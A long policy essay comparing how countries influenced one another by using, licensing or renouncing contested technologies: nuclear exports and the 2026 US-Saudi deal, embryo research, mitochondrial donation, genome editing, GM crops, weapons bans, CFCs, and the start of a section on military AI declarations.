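The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of intermittent talks. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, starting a 90-day review, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Two Democratic senators introduced a resolution to block it, and on 1 December they expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) judged the resolution unlikely to pass both houses. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. Its future is still uncertain because Democrats take control of Congress in January and the resolution's sponsors have promised to keep fighting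 it. President Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must normalise relations with Israel, which the agreement doesn't require.

The agreement is much looser than the one with the UAE. Saudi Arabia does not renounce enrichment. The two governments will spend two years studying whether an enrichment plant in the kingdom makes sense, and the agreement allows for possible enrichment up to 20%. Saudi Arabia also doesn't have to adopt the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger safeguards that lets inspectors look for undeclared activities. More than 140 countries have adopted it, and the United States has required it of its nuclear partners since George W. Bush's presidency. Of the current U.S. partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack it, and they have a joint inspection system. Saudi Arabia will have a separate safeguards arrangement with the United States that appears to cover only sites where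 the two countries cooperate.

In return, Saudi Arabia agreed to work with the American nuclear industry and approved suppliers for 30 years. The reactors planned under the deal are American-designed AP1000s worth tens of billions of dollars. Even this gain is uncertain. A November 2026 Arms Control Association brief opposing the deal cites reports that a confidential letter allows Saudi Arabia to use foreign companies if they offer better terms.

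In this case, the customer seems to have changed the supplier's rules. The United States had championed Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines that require a country to have the Additional Protocol, or a similar regional arrangement, before it can receive enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association warns that if Washington makes an exception, other suppliers may do the same for their own friends. The United States has already moved toward allowing enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea as well.

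### How rival suppliers weaken the terms

American officials had less to bargain with than their predecessors. Miller quotes a 2017 estimate that American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide. Russia had become the dominant exporter, and South Korea and France were also important. The Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than those of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, or KEPCO, its South Korean competitor. In the earlier example, the American reactor was worth $1 billion more to the buyer than its rival. If it is worth less than the rival, the United States can't demand safety conditions in return for it and has to offer something extra, such as military support or looser terms.

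This is why Miller advised Washington against demanding the gold standard. He thought customers would turn to suppliers such as Russia that don't demand it, and the United States would lose the leverage that comes from selling. He preferred quieter pressure against enrichment, backed by the threat of sanctions.

The argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment plants. Menton agrees that other suppliers have historically asked for fewer assurances than the United States, but notes that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in giving customers sensitive technology such as enrichment. Russia also has a long-standing policy of supplying fuel for the reactors it exports and taking it back after use, which reduces the buyer's need to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Saudi Arabia could probably have found another reactor supplier, but it is much less clear that it could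 have found another enrichment partner, so the United States may have conceded more than competition required.

Miller also argues that the United States could replace much of its lost nuclear leverage with access to its financial system, trade, aid and military protection. The sanctions that brought Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement covered far more than nuclear trade, and the United States pressed other countries to join them. If he is right, non-proliferation policy can survive the decline of the American nuclear industry. But this would weaken the case for taking part in a risky technology to gain influence, because wealth and alliances could provide the influence that supporters attribute to reactor exports.

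### Giving up reprocessing as an example to others

In the 1970s the United States tried abstaining from one part of the nuclear industry, the commercial reprocessing of spent fuel. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the country would no longer treat it as necessary and inevitable, and he asked other countries to hold back exports of reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened. Both presidents hoped that if the leading nuclear country could do without plutonium fuel, others would find it harder to justify plants that also gave them the means to make bombs. Restricting American companies would also make it easier to ask for restraint abroad.

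The countries with the most advanced plans carried on:

- **France** expanded its plant at La Hague and signed contracts to reprocess fuel for foreign customers.
- **Britain** held a public inquiry in 1977, and Parliament approved a large new plant at Windscale the following year, partly to serve foreign customers.
- **Japan** had just built a plant at Tokai, but needed American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. Carter's government agreed to limited operation in September 1977, and Japan later began building a much larger plant at Rokkasho.

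These governments had already invested heavily in plutonium, which they expected to make them less dependent on imported fuel. The American example did not change that, and it left the foreign market to French and British companies. Carter said that he was not trying to impose his decision on countries that already had plants.

The policy looks more successful when judged by exports of reprocessing plants. France announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no more such sales, and West Germany followed in 1977. France also withdrew from a contract to build a plant in Pakistan. According to Miller, the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping or restricting each of the sensitive exports proposed in the 1970s to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. But the United States was also pressing the sellers and buyers directly, and the main suppliers were already negotiating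 common rules. South Korea had dropped its plan to buy a French plant in January 1976, nine months before Ford's announcement, so the American example can't explain that success. The example may have made later American pressure look less hypocritical, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the pressure itself.

Most countries with nuclear power don't reprocess fuel commercially today, but this is weak evidence that they followed the United States. Ronald Reagan lifted Carter's restriction on reprocessing in 1981, but it was too expensive for any American company to revive. Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022, after its customers had gone elsewhere or given up on reprocessing. High costs explain these decisions better than Carter's example does.

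The episode is only a partial test of abstention. The United States went on running reactors, selling fuel and making plutonium for weapons, so other governments could reasonably doubt that it was giving up much. Still, the dispute with Japan allows a comparison between abstention and conditional supply. Carter's example did not persuade Japan to abandon reprocessing, while American control over the fuel forced it to negotiate and accept temporary limits. Conditional supply had more influence, although it did not prevent Japan from reprocessing either.

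### Which conditions gave suppliers influence?

Suppliers had the most influence when there were few of them, when customers would need them for decades, and when they agreed on terms. The first two conditions held almost completely for Taiwan in 1977, and its American supplier was willing to carry out the threat. Saudi Arabia in 2026 had several possible sellers and no reactor that depended on any of them, so its government could hold out for ten years without any power station running short of fuel.

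Few other technologies create as much dependence as a nuclear reactor. A government that has bought seeds may be able to breed from them, and a company that has downloaded an AI model can keep running it after the developer objects. Access to a model on the developer's servers is more like a supply of nuclear fuel, because the developer can cut it off. But customers can usually switch to a competing model much faster than a country can replace its reactors. Advanced chips come from few suppliers, who could more easily attach conditions to sales, though chips that a buyer already owns will keep working for years.

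Suppliers also need a way to check whether recipients are keeping to their conditions. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, and the material is hard to produce without large or specialised equipment. Without some other way to check on its customers, a software seller could set strict conditions and have little idea whether they had changed anything.

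## Were countries that allowed contested biotechnologies copied more than those that banned them?

Britain licensed research on human embryos, but it had nothing like reactor fuel to withhold from countries that ignored its rules. If others followed, it was because they learned from Britain or admired it. Biotechnology also allows closer comparisons than nuclear power, because similar countries often made opposite choices about the same technique at the same time. Embryo research fits the idea that a country that allows a technique mainly influences design, meaning the rules of countries that also go ahead, but it gives little support to the idea that a country that bans one mainly influences uptake. Mitochondrial donation and genetically modified crops include clear exceptions to both ideas.

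### Embryo research in Britain and Germany

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Oldham, England, in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for IVF and for research on the resulting embryos. According to the Baker Institute (2022), the committee spent its second meeting learning embryology from one of its members, the biologist Anne McLaren, so that it could make an informed choice about where to set a limit. Warnock also wanted a report that politicians could use, and saw no point in proposing a law that could "never in any conceivable circumstances be carried through Parliament".

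The report, published in July 1984, proposed a licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the body's future axis, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament enacted both proposals in 1990 and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to issue the licences. The UK government describes the 1990 Act as the first regulatory framework of its kind in the world, although the Australian state of Victoria had passed a law on IVF in 1984.

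Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in the same year that Britain passed its own embryo law. German clinics could offer IVF, but nobody could use an embryo for any purpose other than its own survival. Germany therefore used IVF but abstained from embryo research.

According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of the 14-day limit. Countries that ban the research don't need a limit, so its spread shows influence over how countries designed their rules, but not that Britain persuaded any of them to permit the research. Other countries may also have chosen 14 days independently, because the primitive streak is an obvious place to draw a line and a number of days is easy to check.

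An American federal advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, before Britain did, but Congress never made it law. Both countries had the idea and the scientists, though only Britain also had a statute and a working regulator. This suggests that a country that uses a technology and regulates it gives others more to copy than one that uses it without regulation, but this is only one comparison.

For decades the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. Then in 2016, a team in Britain and another in the United States grew embryos for nearly two weeks. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team did so out of respect for an international norm. This is better evidence of influence than the number of countries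 with the rule, because the Americans could have continued. The norm may not last, since some scientists now want a limit of 28 days. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* discusses what that change would mean for China.

Fewer countries plausibly copied Germany. France and Italy also began by banning embryo research, but Norway had done so in 1987, before Germany. Observers usually attribute the German law to the country's constitution and the memory of Nazi medicine, which would give a foreign government little reason to copy it. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Embryo Research* reports that France, Germany and Italy have all since relaxed their bans slightly. Germany also came to rely on countries that allowed what it banned. From 2002 its researchers could import stem cell lines that foreign laboratories had made from embryos before a fixed date, and in 2008 parliament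 moved the date forward.

Neither country's approach became universal. The New Atlantis (2012) found policies ranging from a ban on all embryo research to public funding for it, with many governments, including the United States, relying mainly on funding restrictions. Isasi and Knoppers reviewed policies in 50 countries and found that few had a comprehensive framework. These surveys show which countries have similar rules, but not whether those countries consulted each other.

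### How Australia used the British record on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation is much better documented. Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and carry 37 genes, which children inherit from their mother. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. To avoid passing them on, embryologists move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, or into an embryo made from such an egg. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial genes on to her own children.

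Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015. A clinic needs a licence from the HFEA, the fertility regulator, which also has to approve each patient. Australia's law made it a crime to create an embryo with genetic material from more than two people.

In 2018 a committee of the Australian Senate considered whether to lift that ban. Its chapter on possible rules, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulation*, called Britain's example "the most evident place to start". Most of those who gave evidence recommended a cautious introduction, based on the HFEA's finding that the technique was safe enough for limited use. Most also supported copying the British requirement that both the clinic and the patient have approval. A patients' group told the senators that the depth of the British reviews should give them confidence. When the government proposed a bill in 2021, its health department acknowledged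 that the approach was "broadly aligned with the UK model", according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve’s Law) Bill 2021* (2021). Parliament passed the bill in March 2022.

Australia also changed the model. It gave licensing to a committee that already oversaw embryo research. Australia allowed only one clinical trial, lasting about ten years, and clinics can't offer the technique more widely unless Parliament agrees to a second stage. Children will be able to learn their donor's identity at 18, whereas in Britain they can get only non-identifying information.

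Australian legislators could not have learned from British patients' results, because none had been published. Storen and Smith (2021) reported in *Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Bill 2021*, a briefing for members of parliament, that up to 21 British couples had obtained approval by November 2020, but that the outcomes remained unpublished for privacy reasons. In July 2025, more than three years after Australia changed its law, the HFEA (2025) commented on the news that eight babies had been born. Australians relied on Britain's scientific reviews and trusted its regulator, both of which Britain might have provided even if no patient had yet used the technique.

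Opponents of the Australian bill also criticised the British example. *The Parliamentary Inquiry into Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Bill 2021* (Allen, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 56 submissions to the 2021 inquiry, of which 39 supported the bill and 17 opposed it. One opponent cited the lack of British data as a reason for concern. Another submission called Britain's process "deeply flawed" and urged Australia to decide as though no other country had acted.

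Australia lifted its ban on mitochondrial replacement partly on the strength of British evidence, so permissive countries can influence more than design. The same evidence did not persuade Singapore, whose bioethics committee had recommended against the technique in 2005 and reopened the question in 2018. Center for Genetics and Society's *International calls to model problematic UK mitochondrial replacement legislation* reports that a spokesperson cited Britain's new law as one reason for the review. In 2021 the committee again recommended against allowing the technique and said it would rather wait for better evidence on safety, according to NUS Medicine's *Science, ethics and babies*. The United States and Sweden also studied the technique without changing their laws. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the technique, counted more than 40 countries that prohibited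 it in 2018. Britain's example made other governments consider the question, but only Australia followed it in legalizing the technique in the first seven years.

Clinics elsewhere have used the technique without adopting Britain's safeguards. Storen and Smith mention reports of treatment in Mexico and Ukraine, which had no specific legal restrictions on it. British licensing appealed to a government that wanted to proceed cautiously, but it had no evident effect on clinics in countries without such restrictions.

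Britain's clearest advantage from using the technique was its trained staff. Mary Herbert, who helped develop the technique in Newcastle, moved to Monash University in Melbourne, where she leads the laboratory work for the Australian programme. Monash University's *June 2026 update* (2026) says the programme had received its first research licence and was preparing to submit its application for the next one to ethics review in August. Even with a British model and a British-trained expert, Australian embryologists were still training in the technique more than four years after the law passed.

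### Who banned heritable genome editing first?

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants can inherit the change. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. Seventy countries prohibited the practice outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Governments were more divided on laboratory research that doesn't lead to a pregnancy, which 11 permitted and 23 prohibited.

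None of the 75 countries had previously allowed heritable editing as a medical practice. The only publicly known births from edited embryos by then resulted from the work of He Jiankui, a scientist in China who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, though they had less force than a law.

Most of the bans are older than the technology. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* summarises an earlier survey of 39 countries, in which 25 had laws banning the modification of embryos' genes and four had guidelines banning it. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reports that even among 14 countries with permissive rules on embryonic stem cells, 13 prohibited it. Many European bans come from Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which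 forbids interventions intended to change the genes of a person's descendants. Neither Britain nor Germany signed the convention. It forbids creating embryos for research, which Britain permits, and German critics thought it protected people too weakly.

A rule can therefore spread across much of the world even when no country using the technology has demonstrated it. But governments gave up very little by adopting this ban, because in 1997 no doctor could edit an embryo reliably. There was also no permissive country to compare with the others, so the case can't show that countries would have chosen a ban over a working British-style licence. Marcy Darnovsky, who co-wrote the survey, thinks the broad agreement makes a global treaty achievable, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. She directs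 the centre, which favours such restrictions. The agreement may weaken if editing becomes safe enough for governments to see real benefits in it.

He Jiankui's experiment did influence policy, but not in the way a participant would hope. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes calls for a moratorium from prominent scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing tool. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. South Africa has moved somewhat in the other direction. Its 2024 research guidelines discussed conditions for heritable editing, although lawyers disagree about whether the country's health law prohibits it.

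### Genetically modified crops across the Atlantic

American farmers began growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially in the mid-1990s. The first varieties had added genes that let them survive a weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insects. The United States regulated these crops under its existing food and environmental laws. The European Union wrote separate laws that required separate approval and labels, and let regulators refuse a crop because of scientific uncertainty alone. Europe planted few GM crops but did not reject genetic engineering in general. Paarlberg (2010), in *GMO foods and crops*, notes that European regulators had approved 87 drugs made with engineered cells by 2006. He attributes the difference to benefits rather than risks, because any European might need a new drug but few were farmers who would gain from the new seeds.

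The United States and Europe had little success in changing each other's policies. Europe stopped importing bulk American maize in 1998, which cost exporters about $250 million a year, but American farmers kept planting GM seeds despite the size of the European market. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization ruling in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. Europe still kept its system of separate laws, and America's long experience of growing GM crops did not persuade it to change. Pollack and Shaffer's *When cooperation fails* describes the dispute as one that close allies with a long record of cooperation failed to settle. Congress moved slightly towards Europe in 2016 by requiring food companies to disclose GM ingredients.

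The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty, came closer to Europe's position. It took effect in 2003 and now has more than 170 parties. Exporters need a country's consent before they first send it GM seeds for planting, and the country can refuse if the evidence on safety is uncertain. The United States can't join because it never ratified the parent treaty on biodiversity, but it negotiated alongside other grain exporters, and they secured a lighter procedure for bulk shipments of food and animal feed. Large users of GM crops therefore influenced the design of a treaty that they mostly did not join. Some members also grow GM crops themselves, including Brazil, India and China.

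### European example or European customers in Africa?

By 2010, South Africa and Burkina Faso were the only countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had approved a GM crop for commercial planting. Paarlberg, who argues that African farmers need these crops, blames European influence. European governments gave Africa three times as much aid as the United States did and bought six times as much of its farm produce. European campaign groups warned officials against the crops, and many African leaders had studied in Europe. A United Nations programme, to which European governments contributed far more than the United States, helped African countries write their first biosafety rules. Of the 23 countries that had completed a biosafety framework by October 2006, 21 chose binding laws like Europe's.

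Some of this influence can be separated from fear of losing customers. In *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, Paarlberg (2006) added up every export from 16 African countries that a nervous buyer might suspect of being GM, including meat from animals that could have eaten GM maize. The last column of the table shows these exports multiplied by the share that went to Europe.

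| Country, 2003 | Exports that buyers might suspect ($ million) | Share sold to Europe | Suspect sales to Europe as a share of all farm exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 80 | 47% | 4.0% |
| Zimbabwe | 68 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Tanzania | 23 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Zambia | 5 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Kenya | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Namibia | 88 | 0% | 0% |

Across all 16 countries, the sales at risk in Europe came to about 1% of farm exports, and Egypt accounted for roughly two-thirds of those sales. The figures may understate the danger to organic growers, whose buyers can reject even traces of GM material. Governments may also have acted on exaggerated fears. During a severe drought in 2002, Zambia refused American maize as food aid, partly because exporters worried about their sales of organic baby corn to Europe. Greenpeace had told Zambian officials that organic sales to Europe would collapse if they let GM crops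 in. The fear had some basis, since a private European buyer had already rejected Namibian beef because the cattle ate GM maize.

European importers accepted fibre from GM cotton, so a government worried only about exports could have approved it and kept GM food crops out. China did roughly this, allowing GM cotton but holding back a GM rice variety for years, largely because of anxiety about exports, as Paarlberg explains in Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Robert Paarlberg, Wellesley College*. Most African governments had not approved even cotton, which suggests that European aid, campaigns and example mattered there as well as trade. But Europe did not cause all of the delay. Center for Global Development's *Can GMOs Deliver* points out that many African farmers also faced poor roads and badly functioning markets, which would have limited the gains from new seeds.

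The United States seems to have been copied more in Latin America. Seven of the ten countries with the largest plantings of GM crops in 2008 were in the Western Hemisphere, and Paarlberg thinks American influence helps explain this. He makes the same argument about the Philippines, a former American colony and at that time the only Asian country to have approved GM maize. But Argentina and Brazil also had large commercial farms growing soybeans, one of the first crops for which companies sold GM seed, so they might have adopted GM seed quickly whatever they thought of the United States.

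Since 2010, Sudan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Malawi, Eswatini and Kenya have approved GM cotton, and Nigeria and Ghana have approved a GM cowpea, a staple food. Europe's example may have delayed these decisions, but it did not prevent them. Most of these countries still assess GM crops under separate biosafety laws, as Europe does, so Europe's influence on the design of their rules has outlasted its influence on whether they plant the crops. Ethiopia had to loosen its strict law in 2015 before researchers could test GM cotton. Burkina Faso, however, abandoned its GM cotton in 2016 after cotton companies complained that the fibres were too short.

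## How far have bans on weapons and chemicals spread, and to whom?

By November 2026, 162 countries belonged to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and India did not. Most governments can therefore join a ban while those with the largest armies stay out. The history of biological weapons, landmines, ozone-depleting chemicals and military AI helps show which countries follow a ban, and whether more follow when a country gives up something it could have kept using.

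### Why bans can spread quickly

The best-known account of how bans spread is Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It describes three stages in the spread of a norm, a shared standard of how states ought to behave. First, norm entrepreneurs, who may be activists, officials or governments, persuade a few states to adopt a new standard, usually with help from campaigners inside those states. Once about a third of the world's states have adopted it, a "norm cascade" begins, in which other governments join quickly, often without much pressure at home, because they want to look respectable. Finally, people take the standard for granted and stop arguing about it.

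About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

One objection is that a ban spreads easily among states that have no use for the weapon. Suppose that 120 of 190 countries have no use for it and 70 do. Each of the 120 would lose 1 by joining the ban, and each of the 70 would lose 10. Once 60 countries have joined, membership brings respect worth 3. If the first 60 all come from the larger group, the other 60 in that group now gain by joining. Membership then doubles to 120, which looks like a cascade, even though no country that wanted the weapon has given it up. The bans on heritable genome editing spread in similar conditions.

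The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme case because none of its members has nuclear weapons. It had 74 members by October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

Finnemore and Sikkink partly anticipated the objection. They argued that a norm can't achieve its purpose without the support of certain "critical states". Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state could also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A ban may also affect countries that never join, if breaking it starts to embarrass them. Judging a ban therefore requires looking at which states joined, what they gave up and how the others behaved.

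### The American renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. The country had run an offensive programme since the Second World War and had weapons ready to use, which it destroyed between 1971 and 1973.

Giving up biological weapons was a real sacrifice for the United States, but a manageable one. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that the weapons could kill across very large areas. But Nixon's advisers considered them slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so if they became normal, countries that couldn't afford nuclear weapons would gain the most. The United States therefore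 had more to gain than most countries from a world without them.

Britain, which had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, proposed a treaty in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, then agreed in March 1971 to a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has nearly 190 members.

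The American decision probably helped, because a ban would have been hard to negotiate while the leading Western power kept its stockpile. France, which had also worked on biological weapons, outlawed them at home in 1972 but didn't join the convention until 1984 because it objected to the lack of inspections. Most other members never had a programme to give up.

The Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, did not follow. It signed the convention and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. But within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while developing weapons. The Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the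 scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Two other countries cheated. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 and made biological weapons in the 1980s. South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret programme in the same decade, although the country had been a member since 1975.

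The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lack of inspections also made it hard for the United States to prove its restraint. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making weapons in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that a US intelligence operation encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden programme. If he is right, the United States undermined its own example. But Soviet leaders also had military reasons to want the weapons, and may have gone ahead whatever they believed about Washington.

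### Landmines and the countries that stayed out

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or near them, and can remain dangerous for decades after a war. Most of the governments that led the campaign against them, including those of Canada, Norway, Austria and Belgium, did not depend on mines for their defence. They worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

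The campaign to ban mines began inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which members restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers by consensus. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only to limit the use of mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW and sign it by the end of 1997. The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for the defence of South Korea, which the other governments refused. Leaving the CCW gave the campaign's leaders the strict text they wanted, but the United States, which had the most powerful army, didn't sign it.

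Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and Italy and Britain had stockpiles in the millions. But Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, estimates that Russia alone still holds about 26 million.

The treaty seems to have influenced some countries that never joined:

- **Trade** between governments had almost stopped by the late 1990s, and non-members such as China, India, Israel and South Korea announced limits on their exports. Some of this came before the treaty, since the United States had halted its own exports in 1992.
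- **Production** fell from more than 50 countries to about a dozen, nearly all of them non-members.
- **Use** by governments became rarer. Landmine Monitor recorded more than ten governments laying mines around 2000, but usually between one and four a year from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. The United States has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991.

Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty changed what even its opponents regarded as acceptable. This is plausible, though non-members also fought fewer wars against each other in those years, and rich armies had other weapons for much the same job. Non-members' restraint was also easy to reverse. American policy on mines has changed repeatedly with the president, and in 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine, a treaty member. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

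Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running, followed by Syria. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the global total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the total is a poor measure of what non-members are doing, because it includes casualties from old explosives, and armed groups lay many of the improvised mines.

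### What happened when the threat returned

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Lithuania had no stockpile, so joining had required it to give up almost nothing. It left when it began to think it might need the weapon.

That spring Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine treaty as well. Their withdrawals took effect over the winter of 2025–26. Finland is the most telling case because it had been reluctant to give up mines. It did not join until 2012, and then destroyed about a million of them. A member at war can't leave until the fighting ends, so Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

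The withdrawals support the objection that bans last where countries give up little by keeping them. They are weaker evidence that governments copied one another in leaving, because although the three Baltic countries and Poland coordinated their announcement, all five countries that withdrew were reacting to the same war. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a member. MAG reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, Lebanon soon after a war on its own territory. In December 2025, 159 countries still voted for the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia voted against it, and 19 countries abstained.

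### How far did the American ban on CFC sprays lead to the Montreal Protocol?

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States was the largest producer at the time. In 1978 it banned CFCs in most sprays, which had accounted for about half of American use.

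This renunciation was partial, since American companies kept making CFCs for other purposes. Giving up CFCs in sprays was fairly cheap because manufacturers could use other gases, such as butane, or sell pump bottles. Sweden announced a similar ban at about the same time, and Canada and Norway also restricted CFC sprays. The European Community and Japan, which made far more CFCs than those three countries, did not follow. In 1980 the Community agreed to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% from its 1976 level, but most of that reduction had already happened. World CFC production fell at first, then rose as industry found more uses for the chemicals.

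When governments began to negotiate in the early 1980s, each side proposed a rule that it already met. The United States and its partners wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community, whose producers had plenty of unused capacity, wanted a limit on production capacity. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted the rules to create a market for them. So although a country with an industry has expertise to offer, its rivals have reason to question its motives.

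The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed industrial countries to halving their use of five CFCs by about 1999. The table compares the main explanations for the agreement.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **The 1978 spray ban** | It gave American companies a reason to want similar rules for their foreign rivals | Most large producers ignored it for nine years |
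| **The ozone hole** | British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, which alarmed the public | Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the negotiators largely set it aside |
| **Substitutes** | DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years | DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely |
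| **DuPont's interests** | Strict rules would create a market for more expensive substitutes | It promised to phase out CFCs only in March 1988, after the agreement |
| **Trade restrictions** | Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out | They explain why other countries joined better than why the main producers wrote the rules |

The spray ban had its strongest effect in the United States, where it showed companies that their government might regulate them but not their foreign competitors. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency settled a lawsuit by agreeing to decide whether to impose further limits, and senators proposed restricting imports from countries that did not control CFCs. In September 1986 an American industry group announced its support for international limits. This is the same process as the California effect.

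James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise DuPont's commercial interest in regulation. That interest existed partly because of the rules themselves, since few customers would have paid more for a substitute without limits on CFCs. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to scientific and technical assessments, because they narrowed the disagreement over how much damage CFCs did and how quickly industry could replace them.

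The United States also had little need for others to follow, and its own cuts were not much of a sacrifice. A government analysis from the time estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would come to about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others did the same.

Economists such as Scott Barrett give the trade restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's wide membership. The restrictions gave countries that wanted to keep using CFCs another reason to join. In the earlier example, a country would not accept a loss of 10 to gain respect worth 3. If staying out also means losing trade worth 8, joining is worth 11, which is more than the loss of 10, so the country joins. Money also mattered, as China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a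 fund to help developing countries with the cost. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

The negotiators had also made the protocol depend on the critical states. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, whereas the landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries.

### Two campaigns over military AI

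The United States, a leading user of military AI, has drawn up voluntary standards for using it responsibly. A coalition of campaigners and mostly smaller military powers wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its ten measures include testing, training, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no legal force. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes that endorsing governments also take on the work of getting their armed forces to apply it. This meant little change for the United States, because the Pentagon already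 had similar policies.

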